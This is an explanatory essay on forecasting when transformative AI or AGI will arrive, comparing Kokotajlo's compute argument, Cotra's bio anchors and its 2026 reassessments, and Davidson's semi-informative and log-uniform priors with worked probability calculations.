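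The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why, if Neuromorph would work, nobody had done the same for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms would cost about three dollars. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, but he called Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed. Shah also argued that even twelve orders of magnitude more compute might not be enough, because engineers rarely match what evolution has produced. In a later comment, Kokotajlo listed ways the scenario could fail, including a 20% chance that the returns to larger language models level off within six orders of magnitude.

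### From twelve orders to six

Nobody expected computers to become a trillion times faster soon, so the argument affects near-term forecasts only if it also raises the probability of much smaller requirements. Reviewers of the post objected that it does not. They wrote that showing something could be built for 10^12 dollars is no reason to think it could be built for 10^6.

Kokotajlo replied with an analogy in which you hear that a town is building a bridge and guess that it will need between 10^2 and 10^9 tons of steel. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You rule out the larger amounts and spread their probability over all the smaller ones, including 10^2 and 10^3 tons, instead of concentrating it just below 450,000.

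Kokotajlo also argued from the shape of the distribution. Someone who puts 80% of the probability within twelve orders of magnitude but only 20% within the first six has to put 60% on orders seven to twelve, an average of 10% each. The probability must then drop steeply at the thirteenth. He thought that much confidence in a narrow band was hard to justify.

Another commenter showed that rescaling isn't always right. Suppose a player tosses two fair coins and scores 1 if the first is heads, 2 if the first is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. Learning that the second coin came up heads rules out a score of 3. Rescaling would raise the probability of a score of 1 to two thirds, but it should stay at one half because the coins are independent. The compute requirement could work similarly. If a forecaster thinks the first five orders of magnitude might be enough only because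 of one particular approach, evidence that a different approach works within twelve should not change the probability she gives to those five. She should then move most of the probability she takes from the highest requirements to the middle of the range.

Kokotajlo accepted that forecasters aren't completely ignorant of such connections. But he thought his examples would work almost as well with ten or eleven orders of magnitude, so the probability should already be falling before the twelfth. He suggested that someone who assigns 80% to twelve orders should assign at least 50% to nine and about 25% to six.

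That last figure is a much weaker claim than the original one. A forecaster who spreads a 50% probability evenly over the twelve orders assigns 25% to the first six. If she raises the total to 80% and keeps the spread even, the first six get 40%. The thought experiment shortens her near-term timelines only if she accepts this proportional rescaling as well as the higher total.

### Fixed growth rates

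In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra used single numbers for future hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. All the uncertainty in her dates therefore comes from the compute requirement, and the real uncertainty must be wider. He also expected hardware prices to fall more slowly than she did, halving every three or four years, which would make her dates later.

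Kokotajlo replied that wider uncertainty should also raise the probability of TAI by 2030, since it thickens the early tail as well as the late one. The size of this effect depends on which quantity is uncertain. Where the compute distribution is flat, the probability of TAI by an early date is proportional to the growth rate, so symmetrical uncertainty about that rate leaves the probability unchanged. But if the doubling time is equally likely to be 1.25 or 5 years, rather than fixed at 2.5, the average growth rate rises by a quarter, from 0.12 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and the probability rises with it.

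### What went wrong by 2026

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared the report with events in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Using an analysis by John Crox, he found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation. Her main error was assuming that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 30% a year, when the measured figure was 200%, a tripling. She also made a smaller error by ignoring longer training runs. Together, these errors led her to estimate that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

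Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no model can yet do. Alexander's explanation is that progress is slower on an old, easy benchmark than at the frontier, where more improvements remain. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input.

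The error in forecasting algorithmic progress alone amounts to about 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or more than two orders since 2020. With threefold annual progress in algorithms, today's frontier of about 10^27 physical FLOP is equivalent to nearly 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor and about one order below the short-horizon median. It is also almost seven orders above AlphaStar, so the frontier has already covered the six orders that Kokotajlo and his reviewers argued over. His even spread would have implied about a one-in-three chance of TAI by this point. If no system so far counts as transformative, that is only mild evidence against his spread.

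Errors in the compute distribution are harder to establish, because nobody will know the requirement until it is met. Alexander thinks the anchors did little harm, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same forecast. This is true of the median, which falls almost exactly on that anchor, but less true of the early probability, because the lifetime and short-horizon anchors contribute a good deal to it. Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's to include AI that speeds up AI research, and the forecast for AGI moved to about 2030.

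*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this defence. It argues that averaging helps only if the process that produces the estimates is sound, and that an anchor consisting mostly of computation by nematode worms suggests that it wasn't. It also credits much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute (letting a model compute for longer before it answers), which Cotra's model left out. A commenter replied that this gain is small compared with the many orders of magnitude that training has added, because long computations soon cost more than hiring people. The objection to nematodes is weaker if evolution serves only as an upper bound, but Cotra also gave the region around 10^41 its own 10% weight.

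Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a more specific flaw that David Schneider-Joseph identified. To estimate how far human-made algorithms fall short of the brain, Cotra drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If so, the distribution isn't in 2020 units, and it is unclear how much algorithmic progress to add to it. The effect could be large, because Cotra estimates that changing the model's size by one order of magnitude changes the training requirement by about two orders of magnitude.

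Cotra had shortened her median to 2040 by 2022. Her post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, is not a reply to Alexander, but it describes her January forecasts for software engineering as already much too conservative by March. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and reasons from its measurements of how long a task takes a human expert, which METR calls the time horizon. (This is a different quantity from the horizon length in her 2020 report.)

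### What newer models extrapolate

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo helped to develop, also starts from time horizons. It forecasts the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if keeping it meant losing all its human software engineers. The model still includes a compute requirement. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version used the trend in time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder, whereas Cotra had used biology. The update adds evidence from revenue and from AI's effect on developers' productivity. AI Futures Project's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

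This replaces a range of about 20 orders of magnitude with a measured trend, but the forecaster still has to choose how far to extend the trend and whether its slope will change. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on one such choice. Changing only the parameter that sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

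## Davidson's semi-informative priors and log-uniform priors over time

Some forecasters start from the history of AI research instead of an estimate of the compute requirement. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began. Each year this person hears how much time, research and computation have gone into AI, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

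### From Laplace's rule to a 4% forecast

Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n straight failures. If every calendar year after 1956 is a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of success in the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%.

Applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The Jeffreys prior for a success probability gives 82% within ten years. The rule's 91% figure depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

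Davidson's repair lets the forecaster say how hard the task looked before anyone tried it. Suppose she starts as if she had already seen v successes and v(N − 1) failures. Her chance of success on the first real trial is then 1/N, the first-trial probability. After n real failures, it is

v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v).

The number of virtual successes, v, sets how fast failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. If N is 100, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1/200 with v = 1, to 1/110 with v = 10, and to 1/1100 with v = 0.1. Davidson thought the drop to 1/110 too small, because a century of failure would happen only 37% of the time if the true chance were 1/100 a year. He thought the drop with v = 0.1 much too large, because just 50 years of failure, which would not be very surprising, would cut the estimate to 1/600. He preferred values of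 v between 0.5 and 1.

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other achievements. The 11 major research advances he listed had taken a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he took 1/300 as a conservative estimate. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in a given year, and the rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested an upper limit of 1/130. He called these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

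With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. The range for N gives 1.5% to 8.9%. The 4.2% is low mostly because the yearly chance was already set at 1/300 in 1956. The 64 failures since then reduced it only to 1/364.

Davidson repeated the exercise with trials defined by research effort, which gave 8%, and by training compute, which gave 15%. Both are higher because these inputs were growing fast, so many trials would occur before 2036. He gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. In 2021, his overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%. Assuming no AGI up to 2025 reduced the 8% to 4.6%.

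### Why a compute trial is a 1% increase

For compute, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest training run to date, so each order of magnitude contains the same number of trials, about 231. Defining a trial as a fixed number of FLOP would have committed him to a narrow range. With v = 1 and small trials of fixed size, the probability that x FLOP is enough is x/(x + M), where M is the median, which puts 82% of the probability within a factor of ten of M. A forecaster who can't say whether the requirement is nearer 10^25 or 10^40 FLOP needs a wider distribution.

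He also gave an economic argument. Let A be the level of AI technology and C the compute of the largest run, and suppose that

dA/dt = δ (dC/dt) A^φ,

where δ is a constant and φ describes how far past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is below 1, A ends up proportional to C^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ). Equal percentage increases in compute then produce equal percentage increases in technology. With φ = 0.5, for example, doubling compute quadruples A. Davidson thought φ was below 1 because research effort grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology kept growing at a roughly constant rate.

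The derivation also assumes that each 1% increase in A, the level of technology, has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson acknowledged that this isn't trivial, since equal absolute increases in A might have the same chance instead. This assumption introduces the logarithm into the model, so a forecaster who doubts that probability should be assigned by orders of magnitude of compute can raise the same doubt about A.

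### Falling and rising chances

This framework can't express a log-uniform prior, even though it counts compute in orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude is one trial, the chance that the next one is enough is 1/(N + n/v), which falls as n grows. Under a log-uniform prior over K orders of magnitude, the chance is 1/(K − n), which rises as n grows. Davidson's formula would match this if N were K and v were −1, but v has to be positive, and even a very large v only keeps the chance roughly constant.

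In Davidson's example, a forecaster is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP and 90% confident that 10^40 is enough. With v = 1 in his framework, the probability of AGI by 10^23 FLOP is 57%. A log-uniform prior spreads the 90% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude, at 4.5% each, and gives 13.5% by 10^23. The framework's distribution has such a long tail that leaving only 10% beyond 10^40 requires putting most of the rest close to 10^20. If the forecaster becomes 95% confident in 10^40, the first order of magnitude alone gets about half the probability.

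The table gives the chance that the next order of magnitude suffices in this example.

| No AGI up to | Davidson's framework | Log-uniform, with 10% above 10^40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 31% | 4.5% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 16% | 5.2% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| 10^39 FLOP | 4.5% | 31% |

The columns mirror each other. In the framework, failure is evidence that the task is harder than it looked. Under the log-uniform prior, failure also brings the forecaster closer to an amount of compute that she expected to be enough. Davidson recommended the log-uniform prior for forecasters who have such an end-point and warned against it for others, because an arbitrary end-point makes each trial's probability of success arbitrary too.

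### His log-uniform model, then and now

Davidson took his upper end-point from Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution. His lower end-point was 10^21 FLOP, roughly what a brain performs in two weeks. He reasoned that developers would have to run a brain-sized system for at least that long to fix its bugs. He spread 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between the end-points, at 4% each, and kept 20% for requirements above 10^41 FLOP.

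The largest run in 2020 was GPT-3's, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. By his count this had excluded 2.7 orders, though 2.5 is closer. Removing their 10.8% and scaling up the rest gives each remaining order 4.5%. He then considered two levels of spending on the largest run by 2036 and assumed that a dollar would buy 100 times as much compute by then:

- With $100 million, the largest run grows by about 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 15%.
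- With $100 billion, it grows by about 6.3 orders, and the chance is 29%.

These were the highest results of any of his compute models. He gave the log-uniform model a quarter of the weight in his 15% estimate for compute, but left it out of the final calculation behind the 8%.

Today's largest training run used about 10^27 FLOP, 3.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, so compute has passed the level the low-spending scenario projected for 2036 ten years early. If nobody has yet built AGI in Davidson's sense, six of the 20 orders are ruled out. The remaining 14 had 56% of the original probability, and the region above 10^41 had 20%. Rescaling these to total 100% gives each remaining order 5.3% and the region above 10^41 26%. If training compute keeps growing by 0.7 orders a year, the probability of AGI is 3.7% in the next year and 37% in the next ten. If growth slows to 0.4 orders a year,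 the ten-year probability is 21%.

These figures, like his, are in physical FLOP, so they don't account for improvements in algorithms. If we instead measure the frontier by the compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match it, it is nearly 10^30 FLOP, and each remaining order of magnitude gets a probability of about 6.3%.

Davidson also ran his own framework from 10^21 FLOP, with a 50% chance of success by 10^41. This gave a 4.2% chance of success in the next order of magnitude of compute after GPT-3, and gives 3.7% now. The same six years of failure raised the log-uniform estimate from 4.5% to 5.3%. The difference is still small because the frontier is far from 10^41 FLOP, but it will widen with each further failure.

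### Years of effort

A forecaster could apply a log-uniform prior to years of research instead of to compute. If compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, a log-uniform prior over compute is uniform over dates, as in the first section. A log-uniform prior over years of research favours early dates. For example, if it runs from 1 to 1,000 years, it gives years 1 to 10 as much probability as years 100 to 1,000.

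A forecaster who expects compute to grow exponentially at a steady rate can't hold log-uniform priors over both compute and years. To get the prior over years, she would have to spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm of compute growth since research began.

By the end of 2026, people have worked on AI for 70 years. If AGI has not arrived and the upper end-point is B years, the chance of success in the next ten is

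ln(80/70) / ln(B/70).

| Upper end-point | Chance in the next ten years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 12.7% | 48 years |
| 1,000 years | 5.0% | 195 years |
| 10,000 years | 2.7% | 767 years |

The evidence doesn't show which of these rows is right. The computation done by evolution gives a rough upper bound on the compute requirement, but there is no comparable bound on how long human researchers might need. Davidson used no end-point for time. His formula with N = 300 gives 2.6% for the same ten years, about what an end-point of 10,000 years gives.

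The gap between the 5.0% in the middle row and the 37% from compute comes largely from growth in the inputs. Davidson counted 1% increases in total researcher-years, which arrive at a steady rate while the field grows exponentially. If the number of researchers levelled off, these increases would become rarer, until each one took a 1% increase in the number of calendar years. A log-uniform prior over total research effort would then behave like one over time. While inputs are growing quickly, a prior over years ignores that the field does more work in a year now than it did in 1960, which is a good reason to prefer a prior over compute or research effort.

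Someone who can't decide between the priors can average them, as Davidson did with his trial definitions, but she has to update the weights on the failure to develop AGI so far. If she began with equal weight on his log-uniform model for compute and on a log-uniform prior from one to 1,000 years, her weights are now about 66% and 34%, because the compute model gave a 76% chance that 10^27 FLOP would not be enough and the prior over years gave a 38% chance of no AGI in 70 years. Her combined chance of AGI in the next ten years is 26% if compute keeps growing at its present pace.

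### A power law for an earlier milestone

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a distribution with no upper end-point in *Predicting AGI*, a 2013 working paper. According to *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, they wanted to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, not when AGI itself would arrive. They compared reaching this point to a plane starting to taxi to the runway, and argued for a Pareto distribution, the power law described in the first section, for the "time to taxi".

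One of their arguments used Laplace's rule, whose continuous version is a power law with an exponent of 1. This power law gives a 50% chance of success before the wait doubles, however long the wait has been. Under a log-uniform prior that ends at 1,000 years, that chance rises with the wait, from 26% after 70 years of failure to 100% after 500.

Davidson thought the power law was wrong for the earliest years, because it makes success in the second year, after one year of failure, as likely as success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. His first-trial probability removes this problem, and after enough failures his distribution still approaches a power law with exponent v.

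Davidson also took from Fallenstein and Mennen an argument against the normal distribution. Its tail thins so fast that a forecaster becomes more confident of success each year as failures accumulate, which Davidson found unreasonable after, say, 500 years of sustained effort. A log-uniform prior over years has the same problem later in its range. If it ends at 1,000 years, the yearly chance of success, given failure so far, falls until about year 368 and then rises towards certainty. That would make sense only if the forecaster had some reason to believe that success must come within 1,000 years.

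### Simple priors and the reviewers' objection

The work left Davidson distrustful of priors defended by appeal to simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy. He advised basing a prior on several reference classes wherever possible. His objection applies to defending a log-uniform prior by indifference to units, but much less to his own log-uniform model, whose end-points he took from estimates about brains and evolution. Even with reference classes, he thought that reasonable people could differ from his first-trial probabilities by a factor of three or more in either direction, and the forecast depends more on the first-trial probability than on any other input.

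The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser were among the academics who reviewed the report. In his response to them, Davidson discussed the objection that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Researchers build on earlier results, and nobody could have produced AGI in 1957. A log-uniform prior over compute avoids the objection in this form because it assigns probabilities directly to the amount of compute required for AGI and involves no trials.

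Davidson replied that the forecast doesn't depend much on the assumption. He tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, and kept the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because the model moves probability from the earliest years to later ones. A version in which the steps must come in order gave results within a factor of two of the original's after about 50 years. He thought other reasonable distributions would also change the result by less than a factor of two, but said his argument for this was not conclusive.

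The reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. If she knows that researchers have been trying and failing to complete three independent ones since 1956, then even Laplace's first-trial probability of one half gives a 0.8% chance of completing all three by 2036, compared with 20% when only one is missing. Davidson had reservations about that calculation because it treats the achievements as completely unrelated. Even if researchers had completed 997 out of 1,000, their success would not raise the model's probability for the last three.
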